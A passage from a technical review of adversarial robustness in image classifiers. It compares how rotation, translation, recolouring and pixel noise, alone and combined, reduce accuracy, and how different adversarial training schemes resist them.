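Engstrom and colleagues use a 775-point grid with angles two degrees apart. Its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A network could still fail at an angle or shift between grid points, so accuracy on the grid is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

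Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, offer a way to check how much a grid misses. Their search method, GeoRobust, divides the allowed transformations into boxes, tests the centre of each box and subdivides the most promising ones. It also estimates how much worse the untested points in a box could be, which gives an estimated lower bound on accuracy to compare with the grid's upper bound. The two bounds were equal in five tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with rotation or scaling alone. They were also equal, at 46%, for an ImageNet network under combined rotation, translation and scaling, where random sampling gave an accuracy of 49%. For translation alone, the bounds were 57% and 59%. One of these grids had about 250,000 points, so a grid of 775 may miss rather more.

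### Why gradient search fails

Engstrom and colleagues compared three attacks that could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width. The first starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 gradient steps, each 1% of the allowed range. The second tries ten random transformations and keeps the one that is worst for the network. The third tries every transformation in the grid. Networks with ordinary training had the following accuracy.

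| Data | No attack | 200 gradient steps | Ten random tries | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with gradients alone gives a robust accuracy of 62.7%, but the true figure is at most 2.8%. Ten random guesses fool the network far more often than 200 gradient steps. Gradient attacks fail mainly because the loss has many local maxima. On MNIST, the loss has fewer local maxima, but it also has large flat areas where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fool a network also tend to lie in separate ranges, so a network can classify an image correctly after a large rotation but misclassify it after a smaller one.

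The problem persists in newer attacks. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tests a system that works out an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. This task differs from classification but involves the same search problem. On 100 images, a modern version of PGD did no better than random sampling when only the rotation angle could vary, and did worse than random sampling when contrast could vary too. GeoRobust found the most failures over every range of angles.

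Rotation fools networks even when it pushes no part of the image out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black margin wide enough to keep every pixel in view, and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 6.6%.

Larger networks resist movement better, though far from perfectly. Wang, Xu and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20 degrees, translation and scaling. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 65.6% for the most robust classifier and from 64.4% to 10.6% for the least robust. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that the output of DINOv2, a large vision network from Meta, stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for fewer than 63% of images, by a nearest-neighbour measure.

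Architecture can reduce the accuracy lost to translation. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), two ordinary vision transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy under the worst of 169 shifts, while a design that is nearly invariant to shifts lost 2% or less. Those shifts are cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. Real camera movement is harder to handle because it brings new content into the frame.

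### Training against one kind of change

Adversarial training against noise gave little or no protection against rotation and translation. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise dropped from 98.7% to 1.2% on the grid, well below the ordinary network's 26.0%. Nearly all the extra damage came from translation. Under rotation alone, the two networks had similar accuracy (72.0% and 71.0%), but under translation alone the noise-trained network scored only 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network scored 6.0% on the grid, slightly above the ordinary network's 2.8%.

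Training on rotated and translated images works much better, provided the images are hard enough. Applying one random rotation and translation to each training image raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%. Worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, raised it to 69.2%. The difference between the two methods was larger on ImageNet, where random transformations gave 32.9% and worst-of-10 gave 52.8%. Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long. A full grid search at every training step would be far too slow, and gradient search would find images that are too easy.

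Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its worst transformed version. On CIFAR-10, this cut the error under spatial attack by a fifth without extra computation and outperformed networks with rotation symmetry built into their architecture.

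### What an additive loss does and does not prove

Engstrom and colleagues also combined the two attacks. They ran PGD at every point of the grid and kept the transformation that worked best together with noise. This search takes a lot of computation, but it is thorough because it does not assume that the most harmful rotation stays the most harmful when noise is added. They found that the two drops in accuracy were roughly additive. If noise alone lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and movement alone lowered it by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50.

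The union can produce an additive loss if noise and movement defeat different images, so such a loss is not strong evidence that composition is worse than the union. It does show that robustness to one kind of change gives little protection against the other. We need the union accuracy and the combined accuracy of the same network to measure the added effect of using both changes on the same image.

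On MNIST, combining rotation and translation caused more errors than an attacker could cause by choosing one or the other for each image. The ordinary network misclassified 10.2% of images under translation alone and 29.0% under rotation alone. An attacker restricted to one of them per image could therefore defeat at most 39.2% of images, leaving at least 60.8% correct. With both at once, accuracy was 26.0%, so at least 34.8 percentage points of the loss came from combining them.

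### Union training and the affine attack

Tramèr and Boneh measured the union directly, and trained networks for it in two ways. Both begin by making a noisy version and a moved version of each training image, and they differ in the loss that the network then minimises:

$$\text{max:}\quad \max\{L(x_{\text{noise}}),\,L(x_{\text{move}})\}\qquad\qquad \text{avg:}\quad \tfrac12\big[L(x_{\text{noise}})+L(x_{\text{move}})\big]$$

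"Max" training uses only the more harmful version of each image, the one a union adversary would choose. "Avg" training gives both versions equal weight. Rotations were again limited to 30 degrees and translations to three pixels. The noise budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is half the usual size, so the CIFAR-10 figures look better than they would in most other studies.

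On MNIST, a network trained only against noise kept 91.4% accuracy under noise, and one trained only against movement kept 94.6% under movement. A single network that matched both would keep at most 91.4% under the union, and only if every image defeated by movement was also defeated by noise. Max training reached 83.8% and avg training 82.9%. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding upper limit was 71.0%, and the two methods reached 65.7% and 65.2%. With only 1,000 test images, the differences between max and avg are too small to show which is better. The shortfall from the upper limit, about eight points on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, is the accuracy lost by training one network to resist both attacks, even though each image faces only one at a time.

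They then tried the affine attack on the max-trained networks. The attacker splits the budget between noise and movement, draws random rotations and translations within the reduced movement limit, runs a noise attack with the remaining budget on each, and keeps the worst result. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% under the union attack to 62.6% under the affine attack, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining noise and movement lowered accuracy further even on a shared budget. The true drop may be larger, since the union attack used the full grid of movements while the affine attack used random ones.

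The same test with two kinds of pixel noise, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3.1 points, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits the theory, which predicts no gain from mixing two kinds of noise when a network is nearly linear.

In a footnote, Tramèr and Boneh point out a loophole that shows how separate tests can mislead. Rotated images in these experiments have black corners, so a simple program could send images with black corners to the movement specialist and the rest to the noise specialist. On average over the two attacks, this would beat the avg-trained network.

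However, it would be almost useless against composition. An attacker could rotate the image slightly and then add noise. The black corners would send the image to the movement specialist, which has 0% accuracy under noise. If the noise hid the corners, the image would go to the noise specialist, which has only about 9% accuracy under movement alone.

### Both attacks at full budget

Rowe and colleagues removed the shared budget. Their attacker tries 300 transformations, combining 12 angles with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then runs a noise attack on the transformed image with a full budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on MNIST. They tested both PGD and Adaptive AutoAttack, an automatic attack that is usually stronger, as the noise attack.

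They trained all their defences with TRADES, the loss of Zhang and colleagues. The defences differ only in how they make the attacked image:

- Noise training runs PGD on the original image.
- Movement training tries ten random transformations and keeps the one that changes the prediction most.
- Union training makes both of these images and keeps the one that changes the prediction more.
- Composition training finds the worst of ten transformations and then runs PGD on the result.
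- Alternating training picks one of three attacks at random for each image: noise, movement or composition.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the penalty weight $\beta$ set to 6 and Adaptive AutoAttack supplying the noise.

| Training | No attack | Noise | Movement | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Movement | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
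| Union | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Composition | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Alternating | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

A standard noise benchmark would rank the noise-trained network first, at 53.0%. Its accuracy falls to 18.5% under movement alone and to 3.5% under composition. Union training removes most of the weakness to movement and loses only about two points under noise. Its union accuracy of 49.9% is the best in the table, but it beats alternating training by less than a point on that measure and does far worse under composition. Ranking the two by union accuracy would therefore give the wrong order for anyone facing a combined attack.

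On MNIST, also at $\beta=6$, union training gave 91.3% accuracy under the union but only 44.5% under composition, while alternating training gave 90.3% and 61.7%. The measured accuracy under composition depends a good deal on the noise attack. With 40 steps of PGD instead of Adaptive AutoAttack, the alternating network would appear to keep 75.4%, nearly 14 points more. On CIFAR-10 the difference is about five points.

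### Why alternating beats training on compositions alone

Composition training does worse than alternating training against the composition attack, even though it trains on that attack. The table suggests part of the reason. The composition-trained network is also weaker under the other attacks, with accuracy of only 39.8% under noise and 68.0% under movement, and it outperforms only the specialists on attacks they were not trained on. Accuracy under composition cannot exceed accuracy under noise, so the network's poor resistance to noise limits how well it can do under composition. It also loses a larger share of its accuracy when movement is added to noise, keeping 49% compared with 71% for the alternating network.

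A likely reason is that training only on the hardest images makes learning difficult. The composition-trained network is never trained on noise on an upright image or movement without noise, although either would be an easier step towards resisting both. The effect of the penalty weight fits this explanation. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered the composition-trained network's composition accuracy from 25.8% to 19.4%, as if its training were already too hard, but raised the alternating network's from 33.3% to 35.3%.

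Training on too little plain noise is also risky. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* started from a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ noise and measured how training on each of 21 attacks changed its robustness to the others. Training on most attribute-type attacks tended to reduce robustness to bounded pixel noise. The noise-only images in the alternating mix may counteract this.

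Rowe and colleagues offer an explanation based on stability. For 128 CIFAR-10 images, they measured how much each network's output scores changed when they rotated and shifted an image and added noise to it. The alternating network's scores changed least, and by similar amounts for small and large transformations. Without noise, the ordinary network and the movement-trained network were the most stable, but both had 0% accuracy under composition, so stability under movement alone is not enough. The measurements describe a successful network but do not show why alternating training produces one.

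They did not test mixtures of only two attacks, which would help to separate these explanations. They also trained each network only once, from the same random seed. On CIFAR-10, alternating training was ahead by 7.5 points at $\beta=3$ and 16 points at $\beta=6$, which makes luck an unlikely cause. The MNIST results are less clear. Composition training was ahead by six points at $\beta=1$ and by less than one at $\beta=3$, but alternating training led by 3.5 points at $\beta=6$. Alternating training also took less time on CIFAR-10, about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 for composition training and 50 for union training.

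### True accuracy under composition may be lower still

The attack by Rowe and colleagues first finds the movement that most reduces the classifier's margin, then adds noise. This is fast, but a different movement may work better in combination with noise. Suppose the margin on an image is 0.9. Rotating the image by 30 degrees removes 0.5 and noise then removes another 0.3, so the classifier is still correct. Rotating it by 12 degrees removes only 0.4, but noise can then remove another 0.6, which is enough to cause an error. The attack misses this combination because it fixes the rotation at 30 degrees before adding noise.

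A full search would run the noise attack at all 300 grid points, as Engstrom and colleagues did on their own grid. With 20 steps of PGD, that takes 6,000 gradient steps per image instead of 20, which is too slow for training but practical for testing a network on a thousand images.

The coarser grid may also matter. Its 12 angles are about 5.5 degrees apart if they span the full range, compared with two degrees in the earlier work. Under the same movement limits, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Rowe and colleagues kept 25.9% accuracy, while that of Tramèr and Boneh, also a wide residual network, kept only 5.9% on the finer grid. The networks are not identical, so the grid may not explain the whole difference. Still, both shortcuts overstate accuracy, so the 35.3% for alternating training is best read as an upper bound. The ranking of the defences is probably more reliable than the exact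 figures, because every network faced the same attack.

### Moving every pixel separately

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, replaced the single rotation with a field of small displacements. Each pixel $i$ gets its own arrow $(u_i,v_i)$, and bilinear interpolation fills in the values of the warped image. Noise $\delta$ comes on top:

$$\bar x=\mathcal{T}(x,\omega)+\delta,\qquad \max_i\sqrt{u_i^2+v_i^2}\le 0.3,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255$$

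Earlier attacks of this type only penalised uneven warping, so their exact strength was unknown. Here an explicit budget limits each pixel's movement to 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. By comparison, a 30-degree rotation moves a point that is ten pixels from the centre by more than five pixels.

With 1,024 arrows, a grid search is impossible, so the attacker uses gradients. Each step has two passes. In the first, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the arrows, moves each arrow by a fixed length in the direction that raises the loss, and shortens any that exceed the limit. In the second, the attacker recomputes the warped image and takes an ordinary PGD step on the noise. Unlike the two-stage attack with rotation, this attack can revise the arrows as the noise grows.

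Gradient search seems to work much better here. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 95.6% to 0.1% using displacement alone. Sun, Li and Lin (2021) suggest a reason in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*. They plotted the loss for an attack that combines free displacement with rotation and translation, and found a much smoother surface than for rotation and translation alone. Extra parameters give the attacker more ways to avoid getting stuck at a low local maximum of the loss, but they also make it infeasible to check by grid search how much the attack missed.

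The combined attack was again much stronger than either attack alone. A network that Zhang and Wang trained on multi-step noise attacks was 44.9% accurate under noise, 45.6% under displacement and 11.6% under both. Training on the multi-step joint attack raised these figures to 50.4%, 60.2% and 29.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.7% to 76.4%.

Their headline results are higher, but they come from networks trained with a single attack step, and several signs suggest these networks are less robust than they look. The jointly trained network was 64.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD noise, 68.0% under displacement and 53.1% under both. With 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy under noise alone fell to 52.7%. One variant scored higher under a single-step noise attack (95.5%) than on unaltered images (91.8%).

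As with rotation, an attacker gains nothing by adding the noise before moving the pixels, so true accuracy cannot be lower with noise first. But when they tested both orders on the jointly trained network, they measured 48.5% accuracy with noise first and 53.1% with movement first. The movement-first attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 4.6% of the test images.

These experiments may also help explain why the composition training of Rowe and colleagues did poorly with rotation. Zhang and Wang trained a network on a plain cascade, which has the same structure as composition training, with the displacement attack running to completion before the noise attack starts. Under the joint attack, this network was 31.8% accurate, compared with 35.8% for a network trained on noise alone and 53.1% for one trained by alternating the two passes. All three are single-step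 networks, and these figures probably overstate their robustness.

Noise training raised accuracy under displacement from 0.1% to 45.6%, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that it hardly helped against rotation and translation. Engstrom and colleagues called robustness to noise and robustness to movement largely orthogonal, while Zhang and Wang concluded that the two partly overlap.

The size of the movement can account for much of this. Moving a pixel sideways by 0.3 of a pixel changes its value by 0.3 times the difference from its neighbour. If neighbouring values differ by less than 0.1, the change is less than 0.03, which is within the usual noise budget. In the smooth parts of a photograph, such a small displacement is therefore a form of pixel noise, and it exceeds the budget only near sharper edges. A 30-degree rotation changes many more pixels, and by much larger amounts.

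Sun and colleagues observed both patterns in the same networks. They trained networks with increasingly strong noise attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs. As robustness to noise grew, so did robustness to small local displacements, while robustness to rotation and translation tended to fall. However, their rotation attack used gradients, so it may have missed many of the rotations that a grid search would have found.

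## Experiments with chains of colour changes, rotation and pixel noise

Colour changes, like movements, vary in how closely they resemble pixel noise. Training against noise protects a network against slight recolouring, but it can leave the network more vulnerable to large shifts of brightness and contrast than ordinary training does. An attacker can also apply several colour changes in a row, and the result depends on their order.

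### Hue shifts and recolouring

Each pixel's colour has a hue (its position on the colour wheel), a saturation (how colourful it is) and a brightness. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed only hue and saturation. Their attack shifts the hue of every pixel in an image by the same random amount, and the saturation by another. It tries up to 1,000 pairs of shifts on each CIFAR-10 image, allowing larger saturation shifts as the search goes on.

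Under the attack, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel noise did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images. Adding randomly recoloured images to the training data raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, combined a subtler colour change with noise. The colour change applies one function to the whole image, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The function can move a colour by at most 6% of the range along each axis of a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different. It is still very flexible, because the attacker sets it separately at 16,384 points in that space and interpolates between them.

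Laidlaw and Feizi prove that noise and a uniform change together can produce images that neither can produce alone. Take two grey pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.8, noise of up to 0.03, and a uniform darkening of up to 10%. Darkening both by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and noise can then raise the first pixel to 0.48. Noise alone cannot produce this pair, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08. Darkening alone cannot either, because it would reduce both pixels by the same percentage, and the first has lost 4% while the second has lost 10%. The theorem does not show whether a network misclassifies the additional images, so Laidlaw and Feizi also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 8/255.

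| Training | No attack | Recolouring | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% |
| Both at once | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% |

Recolouring turned the TRADES network's correct answers into errors on 25.2% of all test images, and noise did so on 30.8%. A union adversary, which uses only one of the two on each image, could therefore cause such errors on at most 56.0%, leaving at least 28.4% correct. Accuracy under both was 22.0%, so at least 6.4 points of the loss came from combining the two on the same image. When the attacker could also displace each pixel slightly, accuracy fell to 5.7%.

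Noise training protected the network against recolouring better than training on recoloured images did. Training on both at once gave worse results than noise training alone under every attack in the table, much as composition training did in the experiments of Rowe and colleagues. The network trained on both kept 2.7% accuracy under displacement alone but 4.6% under displacement, recolouring and noise together. True robust accuracy cannot rise when an attacker has more options, so the combined search must have missed some successful attacks.

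Laidlaw and Feizi used an automatic measure of visual similarity to argue that combining the two attacks makes the change only slightly more visible than using one alone. People may still notice such changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, showed altered and unaltered images to 346 participants and found that all three colour attacks tested produced noticeable changes. Visibility matters for an attacker who has to stay hidden, but a visible change can still be a fair test of a classifier.

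### Six changes in a chain

Hsiung and colleagues have done the most thorough study of longer combinations. Their composite adversarial attack applies up to six changes to the same image, each at its full budget.

| Change | What it does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | moves every pixel round the colour wheel | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | multiplies the colourfulness | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | adds a constant to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
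| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | −10° to 10° |
| Noise | changes each pixel value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The hue range covers the whole colour wheel, so a red car may become any other colour. This does not change the correct label for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cars, ships and frogs. It may change the label on ImageNet, which has separate classes for oranges and lemons, so some of the "errors" there may be reasonable answers.

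Each of the first five changes depends on one number, $\delta_k$, and the attacker searches for it in the same way as PGD searches for noise:

$$\delta_k^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\Big(\delta_k^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k}L(\theta,A_k(x;\delta_k^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is the change, $[\alpha_k,\beta_k]$ is its range and $\alpha$ is the step size. Hsiung and colleagues use ten steps for testing, which gives a step size of 0.05 for brightness. A search that starts at a random brightness shift of 0.03 and keeps moving upwards passes through 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18, then stops at the limit of 0.20. The attacker finishes this search for one change, applies the result, and starts the next search from the altered image. Hsiung and colleagues call this component-wise PGD.

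### Why the order matters

Even two of the changes, brightness and contrast, give different results when their order is swapped. Raising the brightness of a pixel from 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Clipping makes the difference larger. If brightness is raised by 0.2 first, pixels at 0.85 and 0.95 are both clipped to the maximum of 1, and no later contrast change can separate them. If the attacker first lowers the contrast by multiplying by 0.7, the pixels become 0.595 and 0.665, and they stay distinct and below 1 after brightening.

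Order also affects how large the noise can be in the final image. Raising the contrast by a factor of 1.3 after adding noise of 8/255 increases the noise to 10.4/255. This chain can therefore produce images outside the composition set defined earlier, where the noise comes last and stays within its budget.

Hsiung and colleagues tested the effect of attack order on ImageNet by pairing noise with one other change. They report the attack success rate, the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack makes the network misclassify. Against a noise-trained network, hue followed by noise had a success rate of 72.3%, compared with 64.6% for noise followed by hue. The corresponding rates were 58.2% and 48.8% for contrast, and 60.6% and 52.5% for rotation. In all five pairs, the attack succeeded more often when noise came second.

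The rotation result is consistent with the earlier argument about interpolation, since noise added after a rotation can achieve anything that noise added before it can. The contrast result is probably due partly to how the attack searches. A contrast change can amplify earlier noise by 30%, which should help the attacker, but the attacker chooses the noise without knowing what the contrast change will be.

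### How the attack learns an order

Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image. Hsiung and colleagues instead use a scheduling matrix $Z$, whose weights gradient steps can adjust. The entry $z_{ij}$ is the weight for using change $j$ at position $i$ in the chain, and every row and column adds up to 1. When each row and column contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the matrix gives a definite order.

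An image can't be half rotated first and half recoloured first, so the attack builds a blended substitute. At each position it applies all $n$ changes separately and averages the resulting images by weight:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j),\qquad x^0=x$$

The loss on the final blend, $x^n$, varies smoothly with the weights, so its gradient shows which changes should come earlier. The update is

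$$Z^{t}=\mathcal{S}\Big(\exp\big(Z^{t-1}+\nabla_Z L(\theta,x^{n},y)\big)\Big)$$

The exponential makes every entry positive. The function $\mathcal{S}$ is Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats this 20 times so that every row and column adds up to about 1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs, then gives each position exactly one change to maximise the total weight.

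Suppose there are two changes, hue and noise, and the exponential gives the rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Sinkhorn normalisation turns them into about $(0.59,0.41)$ and $(0.41,0.59)$. Changing hue first has a total weight of 1.18, compared with 0.82 for adding noise first, so the attack starts with hue. It may revise the order up to five times for each batch of searches.

Attacks succeeded more often when they applied the changes in a learned order rather than a random one, by an average of nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. In ten repetitions on CIFAR-10 with different starting values, the difference was statistically significant for every network. The relative difference can be large, as with a noise-trained network that kept 10.8% accuracy under all six changes in random order but 3.7% in learned order.

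### How much the search may miss

Hsiung and colleagues compared their search, component-wise PGD, with a grid search over the five attribute changes in a fixed order, which was less successful and much slower. Even ten values for each change produce 100,000 images to test, while component-wise PGD with five restarts needs 250 gradient steps. Gradient search did better here than in the experiments with rotation and translation, perhaps because each search adjusts only one number and the rotations are small.

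The other alternative adjusts all six changes at the same time. In principle it should be at least as strong as the component-wise search for a given order, because it can revise the hue to suit the noise. But against a noise-trained network it caused errors on only 72.0% of initially correct images, compared with 95.8% for the component-wise search. It was evidently poorly tuned, since it succeeded on 91.5% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where noise alone succeeds on 100%. The comparison therefore does not show that searching one change at a time is better.

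The gradient search for hue may also be missing successful attacks. The hue attack alone left an ordinary network with 81.8% accuracy and a noise-trained one with 70.8%, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran had reduced the accuracy of similar networks to 5.7% and 8.4% by changing both hue and saturation. Their saturation shifts could remove all colour, which explains part of the gap. But the gradient search fooled the ordinary network on only 14.4% of images, about the rate that Hosseini and Poovendran achieved on a different network with one random guess. Hue is a single number, so trying 360 evenly spaced shifts would show how much the gradient search misses.

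### Training on the whole chain

Generalized adversarial training uses this attack as the inner search in the usual min-max formula. All images in a batch share the same order of changes. Each training image goes through all six changes, with seven search steps for each, even if the network fails after the second. During testing, the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. Without this early stop, the attack's success rate drops by about two points, because a later change sometimes undoes the damage of an earlier one.

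Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started with a network that already resisted noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the plain min-max loss reached 18.8% accuracy under the full chain, while one trained with TRADES reached 3.7%, no better than the noise-trained network. Rowe and colleagues used TRADES for all their defences, which could explain some of their difficulty with composition training.

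Training a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 took eight graphics processors 16 hours with random orders and 28 hours with learned orders. Training on ImageNet, with random orders only, took 64 processors about three days, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours. These figures exclude the noise training that produced the starting network.

### Noise training can make colour robustness worse

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the 50-layer networks, with learned attack orders. "Five attribute changes" means the full chain without noise, and the column for noise alone uses AutoAttack.

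| Training | No attack | Noise alone | Five attribute changes | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Generalized, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Generalized, learned order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

The noise-trained network is 23 points less accurate than the ordinary one under the five attribute changes. Its lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of this gap, since it keeps 24% of its clean accuracy while the ordinary network keeps 46%. Ordinary networks also do better on ImageNet, where the ordinary network keeps 20.6% and the noise-trained one 9.0%, and on a collection of photographed house numbers, where an ordinary network keeps 68.7% and one trained with TRADES keeps 34.7%.

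The reversal may be partly due to the gradient attack missing more of the ordinary network's failures, because noise training tends to smooth the loss, which makes gradient attacks easier. Under Hosseini and Poovendran's random search, which does not use gradients, the ordinary network was slightly weaker.

An incomplete search is less likely to explain the single-attack results for brightness and contrast, because each attack varies only one number within a narrow range. Brightness shifts fooled the ordinary network on 3.3% of initially correct images and the noise-trained network on 11.7%. Contrast changes fooled them on 1.6% and 8.4%. The gap was smaller for rotation, at 8.0% and 9.3%.

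Theory offers a reason for this. Xie and colleagues note that pixel noise mainly disturbs fine texture, and that resisting it conflicts with resisting broad changes across the image. A network trained to resist pixel noise probably relies less on fine texture and more on large areas of light and dark, which a brightness shift alters. The two-pixel example in the section on simple models showed the same conflict, since the weights that cancelled brightness were the most vulnerable to noise.

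Laidlaw and Feizi seem to have found the opposite. In their tests, noise training raised accuracy under recolouring from 3.0% to 50.6%. Their colour changes were small but very flexible, whereas Hsiung and colleagues use large changes controlled by only five numbers. An attack with thousands of adjustable numbers resembles noise, and ordinary networks lose most of their accuracy under it. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for defences against several attacks, argues that tests based on global changes may not reflect true robustness to multiple attacks, because these changes are weaker than attacks that recolour or displace pixels more freely.

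### The trained network still fails on most images

Generalized training triples accuracy under the five attribute changes and raises accuracy under the full chain from 3.7% to 21.8%. It lowers clean accuracy by about five points and accuracy under noise alone by seven points. Learning the order during training adds three points under the full chain but almost nothing without noise, and it takes nearly twice the training time.

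Some of the benefit of generalized training can be had with less computation. In a larger type of network, Hsiung and colleagues applied random colour changes and rotations to the training images in advance, then ran ordinary noise training. This raised a TRADES network's accuracy under the five attribute changes from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 66.7% for generalized training. Under the full chain, which adds pixel noise, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, compared with 21.9% for generalized training. Searching for harmful changes therefore made a larger relative difference when they were combined with noise.

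Even so, the best 50-layer network gets 78% of images wrong under the full chain, partly because the changes are combined. The five attribute changes caused new errors on 15.5% of all test images, and AutoAttack noise did so on 40.2%. An attacker who chose one or the other for each image would therefore leave at least 26.4% correct, but the full chain left 21.8%. The chain uses PGD noise, for which the corresponding minimum is 31.1%, so the extra loss is at least 9.3 points. Some of that loss may come from contrast and saturation enlarging the noise rather than from the combination as such.

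On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it. The generalized training applied the changes in random orders.

| Attack | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 21.9% | 44.5% |
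| + brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| + noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

After the drop caused by the hue change, each further attribute change lowers the generalized network's accuracy by only two to four points, compared with five to twelve for the ordinary network. Adding noise then lowers the generalized network's accuracy by 27 points. Much of this drop comes from the noise itself, because the network is only 20.9% accurate under AutoAttack noise alone. Its resistance to colour changes and rotation is therefore of limited use against an attacker who can also add noise.

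### What noise rankings predict

A leaderboard based on noise could rank defences badly if resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to chains. Hsiung and colleagues re-ranked the ten best CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for noise defences, by accuracy under their own attack. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

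The conference paper is unclear about this result. It says it reports correlations with AutoAttack for two sets of changes, but it labels one of its three numbers, 0.16, as a comparison between random and learned orders. The other two, 0.36 and 0.38, are for AutoAttack compared with random and learned orders. *CARBEN*, a companion paper (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), is clearer and gives 0.16 for the five attribute changes and 0.38 for the full chain.

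The correlation of 0.38 is imprecise because it comes from only ten networks. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.8. All ten networks also came from the top of the leaderboard, and correlations tend to be lower when the items compared differ little. This result is consistent with noise rankings being a poor guide to robustness against combined attacks, but it does not establish that.

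On the CARBEN leaderboard, one network that used 100 million extra synthetic training images scored 66.1% under AutoAttack and 4.9% under the full chain. A smaller one scored 56.9% and 6.6%. Hsiung and colleagues' own network scored 41.9% under AutoAttack but 21.7% under the chain. It had the advantage of training on the same attack that the leaderboard uses.

### Cleaning the image instead of retraining the network

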